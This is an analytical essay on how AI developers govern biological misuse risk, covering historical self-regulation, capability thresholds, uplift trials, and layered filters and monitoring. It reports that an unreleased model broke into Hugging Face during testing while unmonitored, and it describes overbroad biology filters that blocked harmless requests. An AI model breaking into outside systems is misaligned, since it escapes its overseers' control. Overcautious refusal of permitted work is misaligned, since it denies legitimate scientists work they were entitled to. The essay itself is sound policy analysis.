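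In one of the five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed, the company banned the account of a researcher who was using its models to study how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Panjabi finds the case alarming because the virus does not yet spread efficiently between people and someone was asking how that could change. But health agencies need some of the same knowledge to judge how dangerous an outbreak is. Ethics committees, funders and governments normally weigh such a benefit against the danger, and they answer to someone other than shareholders. A private company can normally refuse a customer without giving reasons or a hearing.

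A developer cannot avoid deciding who may use its model and for what. Publishing the weights is a decision to let everyone use the model for anything. Hosting the model without a filter is also a choice, and so is delaying the release until a public body has ruled, which could take years and would deprive every legitimate user of the model in the meantime. Perhaps a company ought not to hold this power, but it has to exercise it until someone else takes it over.

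This reply seems right, but it shows only that developers must make the initial decision, not that their decision should be final. Competition limits the harm a bad decision can do, because a scientist refused by one company can try another. The industry agreement that would solve the incentive problem would also remove that option. If every company applied the same rule, a mistaken refusal would shut a scientist out of all the best models. The more effectively companies coordinate, the more their common rule needs outside approval and a means of appeal.

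Panjabi proposes agreeing in advance on what should trigger a response. In 2023, when H5N1 infected two members of a Cambodian family, his team had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission would signal an emergency, so he could advise against alerting the president. He thinks AI has lacked any such agreement. Bill Gates said in 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to assist biological attacks, and Panjabi believes no action followed because nobody had decided what the response should be.

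### Asilomar and the power of a funder

Molecular biologists faced a similar question in the 1970s, when they learned to combine genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work, and leading experimenters complied. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause.

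Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should proceed, with containment matched to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment, from ordinary clinical laboratory practice to isolated facilities with air locks, and assigned types of experiment to each. They considered a few types too dangerous to do with the facilities then available. The scientists called these assignments provisional, asked for continuing reassessment, and urged colleagues to follow them until national bodies established codes of practice.

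That happened quickly in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, had set up an advisory committee in October 1974. The committee first met immediately after the conference and recommended that NIH use the scientists' proposals. NIH guidelines followed, and they remain central to American biosafety policy. Laboratories had good reason to comply because they depended on NIH grants. The voluntary code now had a penalty behind it, so a laboratory that obeyed it no longer had to fear that a grant-funded rival would save time by ignoring it.

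The scientists also made compliance easier by agreeing to develop weakened bacteria and viruses that would survive poorly outside a laboratory and to make them freely available to other researchers. AI companies could do something comparable by sharing better classifiers, which Amodei mentions as a possibility.

The precedent has limits. Berg and colleagues dealt with containment and did not discuss deliberate misuse. They conceded that the people who built the new molecules did not usually study how organisms survive and infect, and would need help from those who did, much as AI developers need help from people who understand attackers. They also expected rules to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved, and thought many hazards might prove smaller than scientists feared. AI developers may instead have to tighten their rules because each generation of models can do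 more, and it is harder to keep a community together behind rules that become more burdensome.

The reliance on grants also left a gap, because the NIH guidelines bind only institutions that accept the agency's money and a privately funded company can ignore them. When protein designers drew up commitments on AI in 2023 and 2024, they took Asilomar as their "explicit model", as GeekWire (2024) reported, but nobody intended to enforce the commitments, whereas a funder had enforced Asilomar's conclusions.

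### The gene synthesis companies

Companies that make synthetic DNA created their own rules in 2009. Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced that they had formed a consortium and would all follow one screening protocol (Bionity, 24 November 2009). They estimated that they had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes a screening protocol with five parts. Members compare every ordered sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with public sequence databases. They establish who each customer is and keep records for at least eight years. They reserve the right to refuse an order and notify the authorities, and they comply with the relevant laws.

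Several conditions favoured this agreement. Five firms could negotiate more easily than a large group, and they held enough of the market to limit how much business an outsider could take. They had already been screening orders separately for several years, so the protocol added little to their costs. They had also consulted the Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies for over three years. Finally, they had a commercial motive. GENEART's chief executive said that the industry's growth "depends on an impeccable safety record".

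A competing code had a harder start. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* (2009) that the International Association of Synthetic Biology, based in Heidelberg, had spent a year and a half on a code of conduct. The code mostly recorded what had become common practice, including human follow-up when software flagged a sequence. Few companies were willing to sign at first, so evidently firms may hold back from an agreement even when it requires little change from them.

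The consortium's announcement mentions no outside inspector and no penalty for a member that screens badly. It reserves members' right to refuse suspicious orders but doesn't require them to. Companies with the remaining fifth of capacity did not join, so a customer refused by a member could try one of them. In January 2026, more than sixteen years later, Amodei wrote that there was still no federal rule requiring American providers to screen. The consortium shows that a concentrated industry can agree on a common practice before the law requires one, though its founding documents cannot show how well members carried it out.

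### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides better evidence on whether members of a self-regulation programme do what they promise, because outsiders could measure the results. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme with ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

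The codes listed what firms had to do but set no targets. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but decided for itself by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law restricts how far competitors may penalise one another.

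*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme worked. It used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would treat a food colouring like a war gas, so they weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. The emissions E of facility i in year t were the sum, over all chemicals c, of the weight w multiplied by the pounds released e:

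E(i,t) = Σ w(c) × e(c,i,t)

They then estimated, separately for each branch of the industry and each year, how much a facility of a given size s would be expected to emit:

E*(i,t) = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, put on a common scale. A positive score meant the facility emitted more than similar ones. A firm's score was the size-weighted average of its facilities' scores, and its improvement was the fall in that average from one year to the next.

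The study first found that large firms, well-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had most to lose from the industry's bad name. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox interpret this as adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide behind the group's good name. Alternatively, the association may already have had many such firms as members in 1989 and enrolled them all. The study found little sign that dirty firms rushed to join later.

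King and Lenox's second finding was that members improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for differences such as size and starting emissions. They then ran a stricter test that removed any lasting differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, the estimated effect of membership in that test came only from the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it was based on little data. The safest reading is that the programme did not make members improve faster than other firms, and the evidence that it slowed their improvement is weak.

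Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. Non-members accounted for this faster improvement, possibly because the programme turned campaigners' attention towards firms outside it. Members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox caution that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more, that the models explained little of the variation between firms, and that the study did not measure other aims of the codes, such as preventing accidents.

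The result fits the bottom row of the payoff table. Outsiders could not easily tell which members were following the codes, so a firm could get the reputation for following them without doing so. The nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also set standards for its members, but it had the backing of a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice revealed its assessment of a member to the commission, and one case ended in an ordered shutdown. The institute also had fewer members, and they competed less with one another. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm's conduct and have no stake in it.

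The chemical industry later moved in that direction. According to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle (2002), it had by then replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes have impartial checks, a forum for revising the rules, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. According to a federal report he cites, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care improve.

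Self-regulation is harder to check among AI developers than among chemical firms. King and Lenox could do their study only because federal law made every sizeable factory report its emissions in comparable units. No equivalent record exists of how often each AI company's filters miss a dangerous request. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's new risk reports but make a related complaint, that they still rely largely on the company's own account. The leading language-model companies resemble the nuclear industry in being few, but they compete much harder. The hundreds of groups that build biological AI tools look more like the chemical industry.

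### The case against end-to-end self-regulation

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) discuss who should control new data about dangerous pathogens that could make AI models more hazardous. They conclude from the history of American research oversight that "end-to-end self-regulation is likely inappropriate".

Bloomfield and colleagues mainly object that the overseers have been too close to the people they oversee. NIH has run many of the oversight schemes while being the world's largest funder of basic research, and it delegated much of the work to committees inside the research institutions. They acknowledge that this protects academic freedom and limits political influence, but they think it gives too much authority to people who are not objective about the risks. The same objection applies more strongly to a company judging a product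 it wants to sell.

They also criticise vague standards. American policy has asked scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious, and has asked ethics committees to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their members' expertise. Different committees can then treat similar cases differently. This is an argument for clearer rules, but not necessarily for government ones, which could also be vague. Their complaint about coverage is harder to answer. Rules that apply only to grant recipients leave much of the private sector, where a good deal of pathogen research and biological model-building happens, with only voluntary commitments.

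The paper offers no measurement comparable to King and Lenox's, and it concerns data rather than the release of models. It also criticizes government. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, scientists have called some of the decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Moving authority from a company to a public agency would not by itself give a refused scientist a fair hearing, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and a way to appeal to a neutral body.

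The words "end-to-end" matter because the proposal still gives scientists the first decision. The researcher in charge would classify the data before collecting it, a committee would review that classification, and an independent board would write the rules and examine the most worrying cases. In a similar scheme for models, an AI company could make the first judgement and submit it to people it does not employ. If Congress does not act, Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH write the first version, as it did after Asilomar. They regard that as a stopgap because an NIH rule would again not cover companies that take no NIH money.

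## Capability thresholds and how developers measure danger

Outsiders can review a company's judgement about a model only after the company has said what would count as too dangerous. Most large developers do this with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability set in advance. The developer promises that if a model reaches a threshold, specified stronger safeguards will be in place before its release. This approach lets a company hold off on safeguards that its models are too weak to require, and it settles the terms before a launch date gives the company a reason to be lenient. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that a leading AI company had published by July 2025 referred to biological risk.

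The "then" half of an if-then commitment can be strict or loose. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's original 2023 policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company's promises to delay a model have depended on what its rivals do.

### The biological thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

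Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. OpenAI may soon replace its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document because the document no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

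| Developer and level | Whom the model would help | What they could do with it | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts (or a model might do the work itself through connected equipment) | Develop a highly dangerous new threat | Safeguards during development too, even if no release is planned |
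| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Filters, exemptions only for trusted users, continual testing, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced teams that lack a world-leading specialist | Design and use new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
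| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks causing significant but not severe harm | Safeguards, and an internal review of the remaining risk |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security for the weights |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular release is acceptably safe.

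OpenAI and Anthropic each set a lower threshold for models that help novices work with known threats and a higher one for models that help skilled people work on new threats. This split matches Sandbrink's distinction between lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm. Google classifies people by resources instead of skill, and its two thresholds differ only in how much harm would follow. It has no separate biological threshold for a well-funded team, so a model that helped only such a team could cross Anthropic's upper threshold without crossing either of Google's.

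None of these definitions contains a number. They rely on words such as "significantly" and "severe", and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic has also changed its definitions. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By 2026 its upper threshold concerned new weapons, and in May of that year the company revised the wording again, to "better track the threat model of concern". The company now has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Companies ought to correct badly defined thresholds, but a threshold that a company can revise while its own models are approaching it constrains the company less than the phrase "fixed in advance" suggests.

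The choice of baseline affects how dangerous a model appears. Google measures the help a model gives against a world without generative AI, OpenAI against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, against a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines let the companies measure the cumulative increase in help available to an attacker. If they instead compared each new model with their competitors' latest models, the measured difference would usually be small, even as the total help grew year after year.

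### Uplift as a number

Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, which researchers can estimate as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model and other resources) − P(success with the other resources alone)

Suppose researchers divide 40 novices at random into two groups of 20 and set them all the same task. In the group with the model 6 succeed (30%), and in the group with only the internet 3 succeed (15%). The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, however, luck plays a large part. The standard error of the difference is

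√(0.30 × 0.70 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 0.13

and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −10 to +40 percentage points. So the result is compatible with a model that gets in novices' way, and also with one that enables an extra four in ten of them to succeed. The company could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant uplift. A critic could just as truthfully reply that the trial had not excluded a very large one. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 23 points.

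Researchers often report a ratio instead, which in this example is 30 / 15 = 2. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks of different difficulty, but they can mislead when both chances are tiny. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000 is a fourfold increase but a difference of only 0.03 percentage points. Whether this increase matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do. It might matter a good deal for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

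### From question sets to the laboratory

The easiest tests to run are sets of questions. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about the kinds of problems that come up when a virology experiment goes wrong. Models are compared with scientists who answer questions within their own specialities. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below these experts to scoring comfortably above them. Developers can repeat a test like this on version after version of a model, which they cannot do with a trial that takes months. But experts write the questions in technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer.

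In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge whether its answers would help an attacker. They can press for detail and notice serious omissions, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. But they are poor stand-ins for novices because they have judgement that novices lack. Evaluators also cannot calculate uplift from the specialists' impressions unless a comparison group attempts the same work without the model.

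Some trials compare novices who use language models with novices who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial that used only computer-based problems, drawn from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with scores from experts using the internet, the novices with models did better than the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

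A planning trial comes closer to what an attacker would do. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, and Claude Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans contained substantially fewer errors that would make them fail. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models. It also concedes that a written plan is an imperfect proxy, because a real attacker would need materials, persistence and practical skill.

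The most realistic test puts novices in a laboratory. Anthropic tried this in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. The company inferred that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed, although results from eight people are weak evidence for this. It also helped sponsor a larger study.

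### The laboratory trial of 2025

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that larger study, which was the largest of its kind when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Both groups had four hours' training in using language models beforehand.

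Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the trial used a type of virus not known to cause disease. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success before the participants began.

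That measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without models (6.6%). By the arithmetic above, the estimated uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from roughly −9 to +6. Hong and colleagues report the result as a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

On individual tasks, people with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models also reached this goal about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. After seeing how few people had finished,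 the researchers devised a further analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks proved so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if access to a model had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, although it does count against the dramatic effect that many people had expected.

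### Why the two trials seem to disagree

Both trials included Claude Opus 4, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the main explanation. The difference in tasks is a more likely one. Participants writing a plan could hand in much of what a language model wrote, but those in a laboratory had to carry out the instructions themselves. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because some techniques are easier to show than to describe.

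The scoring also differed. Anthropic's graders could give a higher score to a better but still flawed plan, whereas the laboratory trial's main measure counted a participant who failed at the last step the same as one who never began. The laboratory trial's step-by-step results, which credit partial progress, point in the same direction as the planning trial.

The two trials also covered different parts of the path to a weapon. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so its participants did not have to set up premises or find suppliers. Anthropic's trial covered only planning how to acquire a weapon. It is quite possible that models helped most with the stages that the laboratory trial left out, and least with the stages that the planning trial could examine only through written plans.

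Even in the laboratory, the models' help was uneven. They gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers for a task that depended on analysing DNA sequences. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think them less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

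My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it went beyond mid-2025 models.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Slow tests will always have this weakness. The participants finished in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time the results appeared the following February. Developers therefore tend to use quick tests to detect possible danger and slow ones to learn what the quick tests' results mean. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that a model should prompt a closer review before it reaches a critical level. It is hard to say how large this margin should be. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin its policy then required, and that its methods could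 not predict such margins with confidence.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do before the laboratory results existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on the protections that its policy reserved for more dangerous models, including classifiers aimed at biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but Claude's performance on its tests had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the new model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI announced in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive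 evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A simple calculation supports both decisions. If p is the probability that a model really is dangerous, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost, then a developer should apply them whenever

p × H > C

If H is 100 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough to justify the precaution. No trial of the sizes described above could lower the probability that far, so a company that wanted proof before acting would have to wait for a much larger trial or an attack. The laboratory results suggest that models of that generation gave novices modest help, but they do not rule out an effect of up to about two and a half times, so they do not show that the precaution was a mistake.

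The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of C, which has to include the legitimate research that filters obstruct as well as the computing bill. "We cannot rule it out" will probably be true of every more capable model from now on. Once a company has applied its protections on that basis, further tests make little difference to what it does until a model approaches the next threshold, so it has less reason to pay for good ones. Precaution is a sound way to decide under uncertainty, but someone still has to measure whether the protections are too weak or broader than they need to be.

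OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence that companies will be cautious even when that means pausing their own work. According to Constantin, the company paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, though again this was not certain. The same report says that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time because, by its chief scientist's account, it had underestimated what the model could do. The case concerned hacking, but any safeguard that depends on an estimate of a model's ability can fail in the same way.

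### Testing a model before publishing its weights

A developer cannot recall published weights, so before release it needs to test both the model itself and what other people could turn it into. That means measuring the model's biological ability with refusals removed, after further training on relevant material, and with the software tools a capable user would connect to it. The developer also needs to compare the result with existing open models and leave a margin for better training methods that may appear after release. Before publishing its open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to have the greatest biological ability it could achieve, and concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold.

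Testing of this kind measures danger much better than testing the finished product, whose refusals are little evidence of how the model will behave once users retrain it. The results still depend on how hard the developer tries, and an outside group with better data or two more years of research to draw on might get further.

Google keeps more discretion. Its framework permits the open release of a model that has reached a critical level if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it doesn't specify a test for that judgement. When assessing any release, Google may also consider whether similarly capable models with weaker protections are already public, in which case its own model would add little risk. Each such decision can be reasonable on its own, but every release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's assessment, and a series of small increases in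 risk can add up to a large one. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but it must acknowledge the absolute level of risk. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve that decision.

### Developers marking their own work

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, consists of OpenAI leaders. Google refers the decision to an "appropriate governance function". An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

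Weak testing is a greater danger than falsified results. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out, and only someone who looks closely at the method can tell which. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged the resulting risk to be low. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, but outsiders learned of it only because the company chose to publish it.

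Anthropic has since added some outside review to its policy. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version of its risk report, and they publish their comments. But the policy requires a full review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself require a full review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one.

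Testing by government institutes is the best available answer to the objection. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have both tested Anthropic's models before release. Anthropic says it has benefited immensely from this work, and that governments know things about attackers' plans and intentions that companies do not. The institutes, which have no product to sell, can therefore help developers judge which abilities would matter to a real attacker.

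The Active Site trial shows another way to make a test credible. The Frontier Model Forum helped to pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board, so the industry was involved. But a sponsor would have found it difficult to influence the result, because the funders had no authority over the design, the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

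Anthropic describes its work with the government institutes as voluntary. An institute that depends on a developer's cooperation can test only the models the developer offers, for as long as the developer allows, and it cannot block a release based on what it finds. Some laws now require evaluations, but under a purely voluntary arrangement the developer still decides what to do with the institute's findings.

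## Filters, monitoring and the problem of intent

Safeguards on a model have to block the rare harmful request without blocking legitimate work in biology. The major language-model companies combine several layers. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers over the conversation, hand some requests to a weaker model, close accounts, keep records and investigate suspicious users. Every layer works best when the wording of a request reveals a harmful purpose, but in biology it often does not.

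### The layers and what they miss

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards into five groups according to what they do.

| Group | What it does | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps hazardous knowledge out of the model | Filtering the training data, removing knowledge after training | Hazardous and useful knowledge overlap, and a model may infer what is missing |
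| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Refusal training | Further training can undo it |
| Detection and intervention | Checks requests and answers, and looks for patterns over time | Automated monitoring, custom classifiers, abuse investigations | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Access control | Limits who can use the model and what it can connect to | Staged release, regional blocks, identity checks | False identities, and obstacles for honest users |
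| Ecosystem support | Helps other organisations defend against misuse | Sharing information with DNA makers and governments | Depends on what those organisations do |

Refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers were the only safeguards included in every Forum member company's safety framework. The Forum did not recommend a particular combination of safeguards, because researchers were still working out how well each one withstands a determined attacker.

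Refusal training usually has two steps. The developer first trains the model on examples of good behaviour, including refusals to help with weapons. People then compare pairs of answers, and further training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. Some companies have another AI system make the comparisons, using written principles. Either way, the model learns to withhold dangerous knowledge but does not lose it. A user may therefore be able to extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards.

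A classifier does not depend on the main model's good behaviour. It estimates the probability that a request or an answer belongs to a restricted category, and the system intervenes when the estimate passes a cut-off the developer has chosen. Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules it calls a constitution. It can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifiers without retraining the much larger main model.

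The developer also has to decide what happens when a classifier fires. The system can refuse outright, or it can "fall back", Anthropic's term for having a less capable model answer and telling the user about the switch. The Forum lists two experimental alternatives that deceive the user. In one, the system secretly slows down or worsens its answers. In the other, the developer trains the model on false but plausible information about dangerous procedures. These methods are attractive because an open refusal may prompt an attacker to try something less visible. But a scientist may build an experiment on a subtly wrong answer, when a refusal would have let them look elsewhere. The Forum acknowledges this danger for both methods.

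In the slower layers, investigators examine a user's behaviour over time instead of single requests, and the company can then close the account or alert the authorities. These layers matter because filters will sometimes fail. Writing about its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak that works across many requests. It aims to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

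The Forum argues for combining imperfect layers because they should fail independently. Suppose that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss only one harmful request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same requests, 10% still get through, which is no better than with one layer. Biological safeguards probably fall between these extremes. A dangerous request that reads like ordinary research is likely to read that way to the model, the classifier and a human reviewer.

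### Why most alarms are false

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that users hold a million conversations about biology and that one of them is harmful. A filter catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average it produces

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,999 ≈ 10,000

true alarms = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

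so the probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is

0.95 / (0.95 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 10,500

A flag still raises the probability that a conversation is harmful above one in a million, but the person behind any given flag is almost certainly innocent. A filter that caught every harmful conversation would barely change this, because there would still be about 10,000 false alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% helps much more, bringing the probability to about 1 in 1,050. The probability also depends on how common misuse is, which nobody knows. If 100 of the million conversations were harmful, just under 1% of flags would be genuine at the original false alarm rate.

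Having people review every flag would be expensive. At ten minutes each, 10,000 flags would take one person about 42 forty-hour weeks. A second automated filter with the same accuracy could reduce the number of harmless conversations flagged to about 100 while keeping 90% of the harmful ones, but only if the two filters made unrelated mistakes.

The rule used earlier for precautionary safeguards also applies to a single flag. Blocking the answer is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a truly dangerous conversation is more than about 10,500 times the harm of a needless block. A possible pandemic easily meets that threshold when a needless block wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. Closing an innocent scientist's account does much more harm, and reporting them to the authorities could do more still, so a company needs far better evidence for either. Falling back to a weaker model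 reduces the harm of a mistake, so a company can use a broader filter than it could if every flag led to a refusal.

Biology filters burden some users more than others. A historian may never set one off, while a virologist may do so every day. She then loses the best available model for most of her work, rather than just a few minutes.

### How Anthropic loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted a high false alarm rate when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 were, by its own description, narrowly focused on certain tasks in weapons development. It wanted a broader filter for Fable 5 because well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and its newest models could do more real scientific work. On one gene-therapy task, for example, those models made better predictions than specialised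 protein models without being trained for it.

Anthropic therefore redirected most requests to Fable 5 about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, its filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including those caught by the filters for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model. This average is a poor guide to biologists' experience, because most people use Fable 5 for other subjects.

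Users soon complained. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes the blocking as a running joke, quoting one observer's remark that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some people reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. Anthropic had expected frustration. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company chose to launch with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. That is a fair argument for programmers and lawyers, who got the model sooner, but biologists would have had to wait either way.

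Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 would now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give health professionals more support.

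The August announcement applies the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Students would notice fewer fallbacks on elementary requests more than virologists would. An 85% reduction also would not make flags reliable. In the illustrative example, it would reduce false alarms from 10,000 to 1,500, and a flagged conversation would still have only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of being harmful.

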